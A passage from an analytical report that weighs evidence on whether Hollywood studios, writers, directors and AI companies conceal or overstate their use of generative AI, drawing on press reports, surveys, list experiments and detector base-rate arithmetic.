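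He also said that AI had expanded the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before", which makes the saving harder to interpret. Suppose a battle costs $2 million with conventional effects and $1 million with AI. Using AI saves $1 million if the production would otherwise have paid the $2 million, but adds $1 million to its spending if the battle would otherwise have been cut. Sarandos could truthfully say "half the cost" in both cases, and his account suggests that the documentary was closer to the second.

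Sarandos's phrase "half the cost" does not seem to mean that Netflix plans to spend less overall. Gerut reports that the company's spending on content could reach $20 billion in 2026, up from $17.1 billion in 2025, and that Sarandos expected any savings to go mostly into more programmes.

At the Busan panel, the Korean director Kang Yun-sung said AI had cut the estimated cost of his forthcoming film *The Gulf of Aden* by around 40%, partly by replacing computer graphics and partly by streamlining the shoot. The estimate was made for financing, so the final saving could differ. A shorter shoot also means fewer days of paid work for the crew. The A.V. Club pointed out that Kang did not mention lost jobs.

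### The InterPositive purchase

In March 2026 Netflix bought InterPositive, a maker of AI tools for film and television production that the actor and director Ben Affleck co-founded in 2022. According to eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, Netflix paid $587 million for a business with fewer than 20 employees, or more than $29 million per employee. The price is about 3% of what Netflix might spend on content in 2026, so the company could absorb the loss if the purchase failed.

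The price is good evidence of what Netflix expects from AI, but not of what its productions had already done with it. In July Sarandos said it was still "early days" for results from InterPositive. Kumar told Lazzaro that most of the tools Netflix offers come from other companies, so most of the 300 titles probably made little or no use of Affleck's tools.

### The legacy studios

AFP wrote in its July report that Paramount, Universal, Sony, Disney and Warner Bros. had "officially stayed on the sidelines of the AI shift". "Officially" limits the statement to the studios' public position, so it could be accurate even if they use AI on their productions. Min had said in 2024 that Disney used AI in special effects without necessarily calling it AI, and the toolmaker Semafor quoted in the summer of 2026 said that studios never discussed such things in public.

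Even the official position has been less consistent than AFP's summary suggests. In December 2025 Disney announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, license characters for the video generator Sora and give its employees access to ChatGPT. The Sora plan ended the following March, when OpenAI gave up the product. Disney was open about its interest in AI, but the agreement doesn't show that it was using Sora to make films, because the characters were mainly for short videos made by the public.

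When David Ellison's company Skydance reached a provisional deal for Paramount in 2024, its presentation to investors stated that "AI tools enhance creativity while driving production efficiencies", according to *Why Did WBD Mention AI 8 Times in One Call?*, a column in The Ankler apparently written that summer. By October 2026 Paramount had bought Warner Bros. Discovery for $81 billion (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026, *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*). Two of the five studios that AFP placed on the sidelines now belong to a group whose chief had promised investors savings from AI in production.

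The evidence on the legacy studios is thinner than the evidence on Netflix. Netflix gave a number that outsiders can dispute, but Ellison's 2024 presentation only stated an intention. It doesn't prove that AI was in use in 2026, and its phrase "production efficiencies" might mean automatic scheduling as easily as generated crowds. It therefore can't be used to test either Min's charge or a studio's reassurance.

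### Lionsgate, A24 and a film that advertised its method

Smaller studios have made more visible commitments. Lionsgate, which makes the *John Wick* films, announced a partnership with the video-generation company Runway in September 2024. In early June 2026 it bought a stake in Runway, and AFP reported that the two would develop creative projects together. Days later Google invested in A24, the independent studio behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once*.

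Lionsgate now owns part of Runway, an AI company, and gains if Runway's products sell, so it has a financial reason to speak well of AI video. Google's investment in A24, which AFP called "a similar move", sent money the other way, from an AI company to a studio. Google may hope for a respected studio's help in developing or promoting its tools, and A24 has a reason to avoid offending an investor.

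Neither deal shows viewers whether a particular film contains generated images. A studio can own shares in Runway and still make a film without it, while one with no financial ties to AI companies can hire a vendor that regularly uses Runway. But the deals are public evidence of interest in AI, which makes it hard to defend a blanket claim that studios conceal any connection with it.

The producers of *Young Washington* were much more open about their methods. Jon Erwin's company Wonder Project formed a joint venture with Luma, one of Runway's rivals, in April 2026. Their system lets crews film actors without a green screen and place them in a generated world. They can see the new background within minutes of shooting and film another take if it doesn't work. Erwin described the process to AFP and said actors still drive the performances.

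AFP reported that the film had taken more than $40 million at the box office, twice its production budget. This shows that a producer could talk about generated backgrounds in a feature film without an obvious commercial disaster. Studios that keep quiet about similar work are choosing to do so, unlike at least one competitor. The figure doesn't prove that the film made a profit, since cinemas keep part of the ticket price and marketing costs extra, or that audiences approve of AI, since many ticket buyers may not have known how the crew made the film.

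### What investors hear and what everyone else hears

Studios have usually presented AI to investors as a way to save money. The Ankler's column reports that David Zaslav, then head of Warner Bros. Discovery, mentioned AI eight times on one call. He talked mostly about recommending programmes, targeting advertisements and placing ad breaks, and promised to use AI "to increase productivity in all facets of business operations". He said little about filmmaking, so listeners could tell that Warner wanted to be associated with AI but learned almost nothing about its use in the company's films.

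The columnist thought that studio chiefs expected their share prices to rise whenever they said "AI". Disney faced some outside pressure of this kind in early 2024, when Blackwells, an investor campaigning for changes at the company, demanded that it publish an AI strategy and suggested that Disney's share price could rise by as much as 129%. The columnist wrote that nobody explained in any detail how the studios' AI projects would justify such hopes, and that she had not seen "hugely meaningful strides in AI at the other studios".

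The column is awkward for Min, whose own company published it. Around the same time, in July 2024, she told Safian that a lot of people in Hollywood used AI as a shameful secret. Both accounts could be true, because individual artists might have been using AI secretly while their employers made little progress with it. But the column describes studios that said more about AI to investors than their work supported, while Min's answer to Kafka, "Using it more", covers only studios that understate their use of AI. A studio could do both, by exaggerating to shareholders and keeping quiet with everyone else.

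Netflix had a similar incentive to impress investors in July 2026. Its revenue had grown by 16% in the first quarter and 13% in the second, and it forecast 12% for the third. Gerut reports that its shares fell by as much as 9% after the results came out. Shareholders worried about growth would welcome an announcement that AI was helping productions on 300 titles work faster and at lower cost. This gives us reason to suspect that Netflix defined "used" generously, but not that it invented the figure.

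Viewers could read the same letter, so Netflix did not keep the number from them. But the letter identifies only three titles, so it is of little use to someone choosing what to watch. The public also hears from filmmakers who reject the technology. While promoting his *Frankenstein* for Netflix in October 2025, Guillermo del Toro said he would "rather die" than use generative AI. He was speaking for himself, so his refusal doesn't conflict with a count of other people's productions, but a viewer who had heard only him would have formed a misleading impression of Netflix as a whole.

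The clearest change of wording was in how Netflix described INKubator. In May 2026 Lang reported that Netflix was hiring for INKubator, which its job advertisements called a "creative-led, GenAI-native animation studio". It would make shorts and specials with experimental AI methods. After the story appeared, Netflix told Lang's publication, Cartoon Brew, that it saw INKubator as an "artist-led animation incubator" for stories based on its existing properties. This phrase for animation fans left out the generative AI that Netflix had promoted to job applicants.

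Both descriptions can be true, because artists could lead a studio that relies on generative AI for most of its work. Netflix changed the emphasis without denying what the advertisements had said, and no studio quoted in this section issued a denial that records contradict. The workers in Shapiro's investigation came closest to deception, but they were not speaking for a studio. The companies' own statements are selective and sometimes vague, but they do not support Min's more serious accusation of lying.

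Netflix made one checkable promise, telling Cartoon Brew that films from Netflix Animation Studios, its main animation division, would continue to use traditional animation techniques and practices. Lang thought the 300-title figure might make some people sceptical of this, although Netflix had not identified any animated production among those titles. If one of the division's later films appeared on the full list with generated scenes, Netflix would have broken its promise. Whether it had also lied would depend on what it was planning when it made the statement.

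## Whether writers and directors deny using AI

A screenwriter who asked ChatGPT for a better second act knows it, so writers and directors can't claim ignorance about their own work as easily as studio executives can. Min's accusation that they lie about using AI should therefore be easier to prove than her accusation against studios. In August 2026, one director came close to proving it himself.

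### Eli Roth and *Ice Cream Man*

Eli Roth, best known for *Hostel*, made the horror film *Ice Cream Man* through his own company, The Horror Section. Before the film opened on 7 August, people at early screenings suspected that AI had generated parts of it. Cartoon Brew's *Eli Roth Confirms 'Ice Cream Man' GenAI Use* mentions two such parts: cartoons in the style of the old Fleischer studio, which the characters watch, and an illustrated flashback about the villain's origins. According to The A.V. Club, the argument began when a reviewer on Reddit's horror forum complained of "excessive use of AI". Viewers also noticed that the credits list Dark Half, a company that specialises in AI visual effects.

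On Monday 3 August, the entertainment site Polygon published an interview in which Roth explained how he had made the animation. "I have an animation background and I drew it," he said. He said he had drawn the loops and set the style, animators had made the movement more fluid, and an artist had added an old-fashioned jitter. His model was a haunted Mickey Mouse cartoon of the 1920s.

Polygon contacted Roth again, and on Tuesday it added a new statement from him to its report. "I misspoke," Roth said, adding that the film had used AI "in a very small portion of a few scenes".

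Roth corrected his account a day after publication, but reports differ on when he first gave it. Film Stories' *Eli Roth admits to using AI in his latest horror effort* puts the original conversation a few weeks earlier, whereas The A.V. Club puts it on the day before the correction. If Film Stories is right, Roth had weeks to correct himself and did so only when a reporter asked again.

Roth did not say which scenes used AI, how much generated material they contain or how his crew combined it with the artists' work. Polygon asked him and Dark Half for details but had received no answer when Cartoon Brew wrote its report. The missing details matter because press accounts disagree about which sequence he had claimed to draw. Welch (2026), in *Eli Roth Confirms 'Ice Cream Man' Contains Generative AI*, describes it as the cartoon that entrances the children, while Film Stories describes it as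 the villain's backstory. If AI made only the other sequence, his account of drawing this one could be true. He might also have drawn the main frames and had a model fill in the movement, in which case he described the part he was proud of and left out the rest.

Neither possibility fits well with "I misspoke", which concedes that something in the first account was wrong. People misspeak about dates and names, but it is harder to misspeak for several sentences about sitting down and drawing. Roth also ran the production company, so he can't claim ignorance as easily as a producer with six vendors might, although he may not have known what each animator did.

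Nobody has published evidence that Roth knew his first account was false, and in the passages the press quoted, he never said the film was free of AI. The episode is still a good example of what Min was talking about, because a director gave a detailed account that didn't mention AI and withdrew it after people online had read the credits. Screenwriting has no equivalent of the Dark Half credit, since films don't list chatbots in their credits.

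### The laptop in the *Stranger Things* documentary

Seven months earlier, viewers had accused Matt and Ross Duffer, the brothers who created Netflix's *Stranger Things*, of using AI on much weaker evidence. The series ended on New Year's Eve with a finale that many fans disliked, and on 12 January 2026 Netflix released *One Last Adventure*, a documentary about the final season. *Watch Duffer Brothers Debate Eleven's Fate in New Stranger Things Documentary* (Glassman, 2026) advertised two hours of footage from the set and the writers' room. A screenshot of the brothers working on scripts spread online because a tab on one of the laptops looked like ChatGPT. Other viewers doubted that it was ChatGPT, according to The Express Tribune's *'Stranger Things' creators accused of using ChatGPT to write script*.

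The Hollywood Reporter asked Martina Radwan, who directed the *Stranger Things* documentary, about the ChatGPT controversy. Gizmodo's *The 'Stranger Things' Documentary Maker Weighs in on That ChatGPT Controversy* quotes her first reply: "I mean, are we even sure they had ChatGPT open?" She then asked whether everybody doesn't have it open "to just do quick research", and compared it to having a phone on the desk. She said she could not see how anyone would use it to write a story with 19 characters.

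When the reporter asked if she had witnessed such use, she answered, "No, of course not." Gizmodo summarised her answer as saying she had never seen the writers use generative AI unethically, which would not rule out uses she considered harmless. But The A.V. Club's *Stranger Things doc director offers bizarre non-defense of alleged ChatGPT use* says she was asked whether she had witnessed the use of ChatGPT, which would make her denial broader. The Duffers and Netflix did not respond to The Hollywood Reporter's request for comment.

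Radwan's account is useful but limited. She spent a year with the production and described the writers' room as a place where people develop a story by talking. Her footage would not have shown a writer using a chatbot alone. She also had an obvious reason to defend people who had let her film them.

Even if the tab in the screenshot was ChatGPT, it doesn't show what anyone typed, and the fans who blamed the chatbot for the finale had no evidence that any of its text reached the script. The Duffers gave no answer, so they didn't deny using AI, and the case can't be an example of a creative person lying about it.

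No Film School mentioned the dispute right after Min's dare about screenwriters, and described the brothers as "apparently getting caught". Radwan's remark that everybody has ChatGPT open is almost the same as Min's claim, but she offered it as a defence. If a chatbot is as ordinary as a phone on the desk, writers have nothing to confess, but Min thinks they are hiding their use of it. Evidence of hiding has to come from people who have admitted it to a reporter.

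### People who use AI in secret

In August 2025, five Hollywood insiders said in Business Insider's *Don't ask, don't tell* that they dreaded any association with AI. One of them, a documentary producer, had used it to create a story treatment, a detailed overview of a proposed film. This saved weeks of work, and the producer believed the extra time had given the final product an edge. The producer feared what would happen if their partners found out: "It's a quick and short road to getting blackballed."

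A second producer spoke of "a don't-ask-don't-tell use in Hollywood" about six months before Min applied the same phrase to the Academy. This person explained that producers already struggle at times to show that they add value, and that using AI could strengthen the argument that they don't. That motive is believable, and it would give even a producer who thinks the software is wonderful a reason to keep quiet about how much of the job it can do.

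Sam Tung, a storyboard artist on the Animation Guild's AI committee, said on the record that several artists had told him clients asked them to recreate or repaint an image made with AI, which he called "laundering". His account is second-hand, and he speaks for a union that worries about AI, but it agrees with Lila Shapiro's earlier reporting in Vulture. The client in such a case knows where the image came from and wants a version that looks handmade, so the artist isn't necessarily the one deceiving anybody.

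The documentary producer practiced a kind of deception by handing partners a treatment and letting them assume that a person wrote it, even if nobody asked. But the article does not describe anyone who falsely denied using AI when asked directly. It also can't show how common secret AI use is, since a reporter who looks for secret users will find some whether they make up 5% of the industry or 95%. Business Insider acknowledged that AI use in Hollywood is hard to quantify.

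Verena Puhm, who runs a studio in Los Angeles for the AI company Luma, predicted in the same article that people would be "speaking much more openly" within six months. Six months later, Min told Kafka that everyone was lying. LAist's undated *Meet the filmmakers who (not so secretly) love AI* also found few people willing to praise AI in public, for fear of seeming to be "siding with the machines". But Puhm was partly right, since some well-known filmmakers talk freely about AI.

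### Open users and refusers

Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, is the most relevant of them because Min's dare was about screenwriters. In early 2025, Barmack's *7 Big Oscar Categories AI Will Blow Up* described him as "bullish on using chatbots". Darren Aronofsky worked with Google DeepMind on short films that used its video generator, Veo. James Cameron denounced AI in 2023, joined the board of the AI company Stability AI in 2024 and has said he wants AI to cut the cost of films like his. Jon Erwin explained how he made *Young Washington*. The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era* reports that AI put a raging torrent into a 50-foot trench in the film.

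These four men show that not all creative people deny using AI, but they are not typical. Cameron sits on an AI company's board, Aronofsky had Google as a partner, and all four have careers that could survive a brief online backlash. A writer looking for a first staff job has more to lose. Openness may well rise with fame, in which case the filmmakers whom journalists quote would be more candid than the rest of the industry.

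Other filmmakers refuse to use AI. Kane Parsons, the 20-year-old director of *Backrooms*, told The Australian that he would probably make generative AI disappear if he could. "Creatively, I get no enjoyment from using those tools," he said, in remarks that Bloody Disgusting's *'Backrooms' Director Kane Parsons Is No Fan of Generative AI* reprinted. He would like to make art about the look of AI images without using AI. His refusal evidently did not stop him from competing, since his film was then the most popular in the world.

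Min dared Kafka to find a screenwriter, but Parsons was speaking as a director. Guillermo del Toro, who said he would rather die than use generative AI, is a closer match because he wrote the screenplay of *Frankenstein* as well as directing it. If he is telling the truth, and nothing suggests otherwise, he meets Min's challenge.

A claim about "most screenwriters" could be true despite many such exceptions. If 600 of 1,000 screenwriters used chatbots, a reporter could still interview 400 who honestly said they refused to. Refusers who appear in the press also tend to be people with strong opinions who were promoting a film. Seventy refusals from 100 randomly chosen screenwriters would be powerful evidence against "most", but 70 collected from interviews over two years would be almost worthless for testing the claim, as would 70 confessions.

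### What creative workers told an AI interviewer

In late 2025, Anthropic used a tool built on Claude to hold 1,250 automated interviews with professionals about their views of AI, including 125 with people in creative work. The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds* reports that many of the creative workers hid their use of AI from colleagues. According to Innovative Human Capital, 97% of the creative workers said AI made them more efficient.

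Nearly all of the participants must have been using AI already, since 97% reported gains from it and hardly anybody notices gains from a tool they don't use. Someone who hates AI is also unlikely to agree to be interviewed by one. The figures can therefore show how users feel, but not what share of creative people use AI, and Min's claim about screenwriters depends on that share.

The interviews offer some support for the idea that people who use AI keep quiet about it. Social stigma came up with 70% of the creative workers, but also with 69% of the 1,000 people from the general workforce. With only 125 creative workers interviewed, chance alone could move their figure by about eight points in either direction. If the two percentages measure roughly the same thing, embarrassment about AI is not peculiar to Hollywood. Fear of stigma also doesn't show that people deny using AI, since someone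 can worry about what colleagues would think and still tell the truth when one of them asks.

Another comparison in the study suggests that some people may unintentionally misdescribe their work. AIgazine's *Anthropic's AI Interviewer Studies 1,250 Workers Across Industries* reports that workers described 65% of their AI use as augmentation (working on a task with the software) and 35% as automation (handing the task over). In logs of conversations with Claude, the shares were 47% and 49%. The interviewees may differ from the people in the logs, so the gap is only suggestive. But a screenwriter could sincerely believe they use AI only for notes even though their chat history contains many finished scenes.

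### What students say about themselves and about each other

People often answer questions in ways that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago looked for this bias in a survey of 338 university students, which they presented at a conference in April 2026 as *Underreporting of AI use*. They asked the students about their own use of AI and their peers' use. About 60% said they used it, while the figure for their peers was about 90%.

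In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas says the median student estimated that other people used AI four to five days a week, while the largest group said they used it themselves zero to one day a week.

This method relies on everyone surveyed also being somebody else's peer. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* explains that the two answers should therefore estimate the same quantity, so a large gap means at least one is wrong. The researchers then showed the result to undergraduates in a second survey and asked them to explain it. The students mostly cited shame and the fear of looking unable to do the work.

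KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, pointed out that students might be under-reporting their own use, overestimating that of others, or both. The second survey doesn't fully settle this, because students who hear about a gap can come up with a plausible reason for it, and shame comes to mind more readily than bad guessing. Students can overestimate others' use because one classmate with ChatGPT open in a lecture is more memorable than nine taking notes by hand. The bias is probably real, but the true figure could be anywhere between 60% and 90%.

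Min's claim is an estimate of what her peers do, not an admission about herself. Her guess that 98% of writers had ChatGPT on their devices was the same kind of estimate. An insider's estimate may well be closer to the truth than what writers admit about themselves. But it may also be inflated, as students' guesses about their peers are, and the risk is greater for someone who hears gossip for a living.

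Two smaller studies show that whether people admit to using AI depends on whom they are telling. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, who overwhelmingly hid their use of AI from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs and dimming their screens. Eight of them were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used the tools openly. Some felt guilty about hiding their use but continued to do so.

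In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), about a third of the students who had generated code with AI admitted plagiarism in an anonymous survey. When the researchers invited 15 students to an interview about it, only one accepted.

The percentages from these studies don't apply to Hollywood. Students are young, use AI heavily and work under rules about cheating, whereas a professional writer may be using a chatbot in a way that no contract forbids. The motive for hiding AI use applies much better, since Business Insider's second producer was afraid of looking dispensable, which is close to a student's fear of looking incompetent. The programming study also suggests that writers might be quite frank in an anonymous questionnaire even if nearly all of them refused to talk to a journalist, so the shortage of public confessions is poor evidence either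 way.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how many people have done something embarrassing without asking any of them to admit it. Imagine one for screenwriters, with invented numbers. The researchers divide 600 writers at random into two groups of 300. Everyone in the first group sees four harmless statements:

- I have sold a script.
- I have worked on an animated series.
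- I write in the mornings.
- I have lived outside California.

People in the first group report only how many of four statements are true of them, not which ones. People in the second group get the same four plus a fifth, "I have used a chatbot to help write a script", and also report only a total.

A writer who answers "three" has confessed to nothing, because any three of the five could be true. But since chance alone decided who went into which group, the harmless statements should add up to about the same average in both. Any difference comes from the fifth statement. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.7, the estimate is

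2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6

or 60% of writers.

The privacy has a price, because the answers to the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If the totals in each group have a standard deviation of 1, meaning that a typical answer lies about one statement from the average, the standard error of the difference is

√(1²/300 + 1²/300) ≈ 0.082

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 16 percentage points. The true share could reasonably be anywhere from 44% to 76%. The experiment would not even show that most screenwriters use chatbots.

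The list could still show that writers under-report using AI. Suppose the researchers asked another 300 writers directly and 30% said yes, with a much smaller margin of about 5 points. The gap between the two methods would be 30 points, give or take about 17, so chance would be a poor explanation. If the list had given an estimate of 40% instead, the gap would have been 10 points with a similar margin, and the researchers couldn't have told whether writers were hiding anything. Shrinking the list's margin to 5 points would take about 3,000 writers in each group.

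The method also works only if people report the total honestly and the fifth statement doesn't change how they count the other four. Someone for whom all five are true loses the protection, because answering "five" reveals that every statement is true. Researchers therefore include one statement that almost everyone will accept and another that almost everyone will reject. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of work on this bias, warns that methods meant to reduce it can backfire by confusing people or making the question seem more sensitive. For example, a screenwriter may wonder why a statement about chatbots appears among statements about mornings and California.

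### Two list experiments about AI

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with 1,386 undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023. When asked directly, 9.6% said they had cheated with ChatGPT. The list experiment gave an estimate of 23.7%, and the researchers concluded that students were hiding their cheating. The gap of 14 percentage points has a standard error of 7, so it is barely statistically significant by the usual standard. The students risked failing a course for a first offence and expulsion for a repeat offence, which probably gave them a stronger reason to lie than most survey respondents have.

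The same students were frank about their plans. When asked directly whether they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, 22.5% said yes, almost exactly the share estimated from the list. People seem more willing to admit what they plan to do than what they have done, perhaps because a plan carries no punishment.

A larger experiment found no clear sign that people were hiding their AI use. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 people who take part in paid online studies on Prolific. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a study. The estimate from the list was 14.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

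The researchers also had records of people's actual AI use, which studies of Hollywood lack. A separate group of 408 participants, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, had donated their chat histories, and the researchers matched these with the times when the participants had worked on studies. In this group, 68.4% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study.

The 68% and 14% figures aren't directly comparable, because the 14% comes from a sample that includes people who rarely or never use ChatGPT. But about 63% of the people surveyed said they used it weekly. If they behaved like those who donated their histories, at least 43% of the whole sample (0.63 × 0.684) had used AI on a study, three times what the list experiment found. Some of them may have forgotten a single question they typed two years ago, or not thought of it as help. The 68% could also be too high. People in that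 group had made nearly 1,750 submissions each on average, and an AI model decided which ones involved assistance, so even rare errors could count someone who had never used AI on a study as having done so once. Still, the comparison suggests that a list experiment can give inaccurate results when people have forgotten what they did, even if it protects those who are afraid to answer.

Although more than two-thirds of the group had used ChatGPT on a study at some point, the chat histories show that it helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. If screenwriters were similar, most could truthfully say in a survey that they had used a chatbot on a script, and Min's picture of a writer who never faces a blank page without one would still be badly wrong. Screenwriters may use chatbots far more than people who are paid to fill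 in questionnaires. A survey would need to cover how often writers use chatbots and for what, because a yes-or-no question can't distinguish occasional use from routine use.

### Why text detectors can't settle it

An alternative to asking writers is to run their scripts through software that claims to recognise AI-written text. How far one can trust a flag from such a detector depends on what share of scripts is AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written scripts and wrongly flags 2% of those that people wrote. The example below applies these rates to 1,000 invented scripts in two versions of Hollywood, each with a different share of AI-written scripts.

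| | 20% of scripts are AI-written | 2% of scripts are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written scripts | 200 | 20 |
| of which the detector flags | 160 | 16 |
| Human-written scripts | 800 | 980 |
| of which the detector flags | 16 | about 20 |
| Share of flagged scripts that are AI-written | 91% | 45% |

The same detector's flags are usually right in the first column, where AI-written scripts are more common, but in the second, more than half of the flagged writers had not used AI. Knowing which column describes Hollywood requires knowing how common AI-written scripts are, which the detector was supposed to determine.

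There is a partial way around this. Someone who wanted only the overall share, and was willing to accuse nobody, could work backwards from the total number of flags:

share of AI-written scripts = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first column the detector flags 17.6% of all scripts, and (0.176 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) gives the correct answer of 20%. But the formula works only if both error rates are accurate for screenplays, which have clipped descriptions and short lines of dialogue. In the second column the detector flags about 3.6%. If the real false-alarm rate for screenplays were 5% instead of 2%, human writing alone would be expected to produce more flags than that, and the formula would give a negative number of AI-written scripts. Sehgal and colleagues say existing detection tools are error-prone and disagree markedly with each other.

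Film scripts add another difficulty because several people may rewrite them before filming. A scene that began in a chatbot can go through two drafts by its author, a polish by someone else and changes on set. If none of the chatbot's sentences survive, a detector has no AI text to find, and it is debatable whether the scene is still "AI-written".

A detector also can't identify a writer who used a chatbot only to brainstorm, because the script contains no generated text. Sehgal and colleagues had a similar problem because about half of the assisted submissions included answers such as ratings and multiple choices, which Prolific's own detector doesn't examine.

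Chat histories would show such use, and researchers could in principle study screenwriters' histories as Sehgal and colleagues studied those of survey-takers, but they would need volunteers. Of the 767 ChatGPT users who had donated their histories for an earlier study, 425 also shared their work records. Those who declined had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which is reassuring for the later study. A screenwriter whose chats contain an unpublished script, and who may have publicly denied using AI, would have much stronger reasons to decline.

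## What AI companies claim their tools can do

Min's charge that AI companies lie about their products should be easier to check than whether a writer uses AI in private, because anyone with an account can try the product. But arguments about it tend to mix up three achievements. A convincing clip has to look real for a few seconds on a phone. A usable shot has to match the shots on either side of it, hold up on a cinema screen and change when the director asks. A whole film needs hundreds of such shots, characters who stay the same throughout, and a story. A tool that makes very convincing clips can still be a long way from making a whole film.

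| Achievement | Had anyone shown it by December 2026? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing clip | Yes, although critics dispute how much filmed footage went into the most famous one | Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt |
| A usable shot in a finished film | Yes | More than 100 shots in *Young Washington* |
| A whole film | Yes, if it means that AI generated every image. No, if it means that one person can match a Hollywood release alone | *Gods Don't Give Gifts* |

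### Tom Cruise against Brad Pitt

On 10 February 2026 the Irish director Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second clip on X in which Cruise and Pitt fight on a crumbling rooftop. "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," he wrote, in a post that Kotaku (2026) reprinted. Seedance 2.0 was then the newest video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. It was a frightened screenwriter, Rhett Reese of the *Deadpool* films, rather than ByteDance, who by the next day was predicting that one person at a computer would soon make a movie indistinguishable from Hollywood's.

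ByteDance's own claims were vaguer. The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) quotes a news release that praised Seedance's "physical accuracy, realism and controllability" and called it suitable for professional work. "Physical accuracy" is hard to disprove without a number, but it looks generous given that even the later Seedance 2.5 scored poorly for mechanics in the PVBench tests.

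Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in visual effects, didn't believe Robinson's account. He wrote that he had found footage on Seedance's website of two stuntmen performing the same fight in front of a green screen, which ByteDance had used to demonstrate an anime-style scene. He published a side-by-side comparison and asked whether Robinson's input had also included that footage and pictures of the actors' faces. The A.V. Club repeated the charge in *Hollywood uncooked* but could not find the footage on the site, where many links were broken. Landymore went further than Peterson and stated as fact that the clip was a reskin.

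Robinson repeated his account in The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker’s AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026), published about a month after the clip, saying he typed a two-line prompt and got the sequence minutes later. He called it "a dumb joke". The interview doesn't mention Peterson's evidence. ByteDance's statement to the press covered copyright and actors' likenesses but did not explain how the clip was made.

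The matching choreography is Peterson's best evidence. Two lines of text specify almost none of the movements, so two separate generations would be very unlikely to match blow for blow. ARY News' *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt* (2026) adds that Robinson posted other versions with different dialogue and camera angles but the same core choreography, which suggests that something besides the text controlled the movement. That need not have been the stuntmen, because Robinson could have used his first generated clip to guide the rest. Peterson also pointed out that none of the punches land, but this is weaker evidence because the punches in filmed fights, which a model would have been trained on, mostly miss on purpose.

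Robinson and Peterson could both be right. Dreamina's *Green Screen vs Seedance 2.5*, which is ByteDance marketing, invites customers to upload a green-screen video and promises that the model will reproduce its movement. If Robinson did something similar with the earlier version, his prompt was still two lines long, but his post left out the most important input. A record of every file he uploaded would show whether he did.

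According to Peterson himself, the software gave two stuntmen famous faces and built a rooftop around them. That is arguably closer to what an effects company needs than a fight generated from scratch. But no major studio could have put the result in a film. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told The New York Times that companies bound by its contracts would need informed consent from both men whose faces were used.

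### *Critterz* and the Cannes deadline

OpenAI backed *Critterz*, an animated feature about woodland creatures, to show that its tools could produce a whole film. The film grew out of images that Chad Nelson, now a creative strategist at OpenAI, made with the company's image generator. The Decoder's *OpenAI backs "Critterz" to show generative AI can deliver* reports that the producers were aiming for a premiere at the Cannes Film Festival and a worldwide release in 2026. The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model* puts the budget at under $30 million and the planned schedule at about nine months, compared with three years for similar traditional animation.

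Min took the plan at face value. "Critterz is going to the Cannes Film Festival," she told Safian in their December 2025 Masters of Scale interview.

The film got only as far as the Cannes market, where a sales company showed buyers early footage. Bloomberg Law's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (May 2026) reported that the producers now planned to release it in the first quarter of 2027. They also needed a new AI partner because OpenAI had shut down Sora, the video generator they relied on.

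The shutdown only partly explains the missed premiere. OpenAI announced it in March and closed the app on 26 April, but The Next Web reports that the API, which lets other companies' software use the model, was due to stay open until 24 September. A film due on screen in May should have been nearly finished by March, so *Critterz* was probably running late before it lost its main tool.

The project was publicly under way by December 2025, so a release in January 2027 would come at least 13 months later. That would miss the nine-month target but still be much faster than three years. Missing the target would not make the schedule a lie, because the producers may have sincerely believed it. By May they had not said which tools had replaced Sora. Their final spending will show whether they kept to the budget.

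### Disney's billion-dollar plan for Sora

Disney's December 2025 agreement with OpenAI over Sora lasted about three months. The Next Web says the Sora app peaked at roughly a million users, lost more than half of them and used about $1 million of computing a day. If those figures are right, each remaining user cost OpenAI more than $2 a day. Disney reportedly learned of Sora's closure less than an hour before the public did.

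massiveflux, in *Hollywood Gets AI-curious*, passes on another explanation, from the technology reporter Alex Heath. OpenAI was racing Anthropic to sell coding tools and no longer wanted to spend scarce chips on what one executive called "side quests".

Neither explanation concerns picture quality, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Sora couldn't make the short videos Disney wanted. Disney wrongly assumed that OpenAI would keep running the product. There is no evidence that OpenAI knew in December that it would close Sora in March, so this is not a case of lying about capability. But a feature film can take years, and a producer who builds one around another company's model needs to know that the model will still exist at the end, which a demonstration clip can't show.

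massiveflux also quotes the novelist Cory Doctorow, who argues that AI art exists mainly to create buzz. Replacing every working illustrator would save so little in wages, he says, that the real purpose must be to convince the public that AI is amazing. This fits OpenAI fairly well, since it dropped video when it needed the chips elsewhere. It is much less persuasive about Runway and Luma, which depend on people who make films and advertisements.

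### How *Young Washington* put actors in generated surroundings

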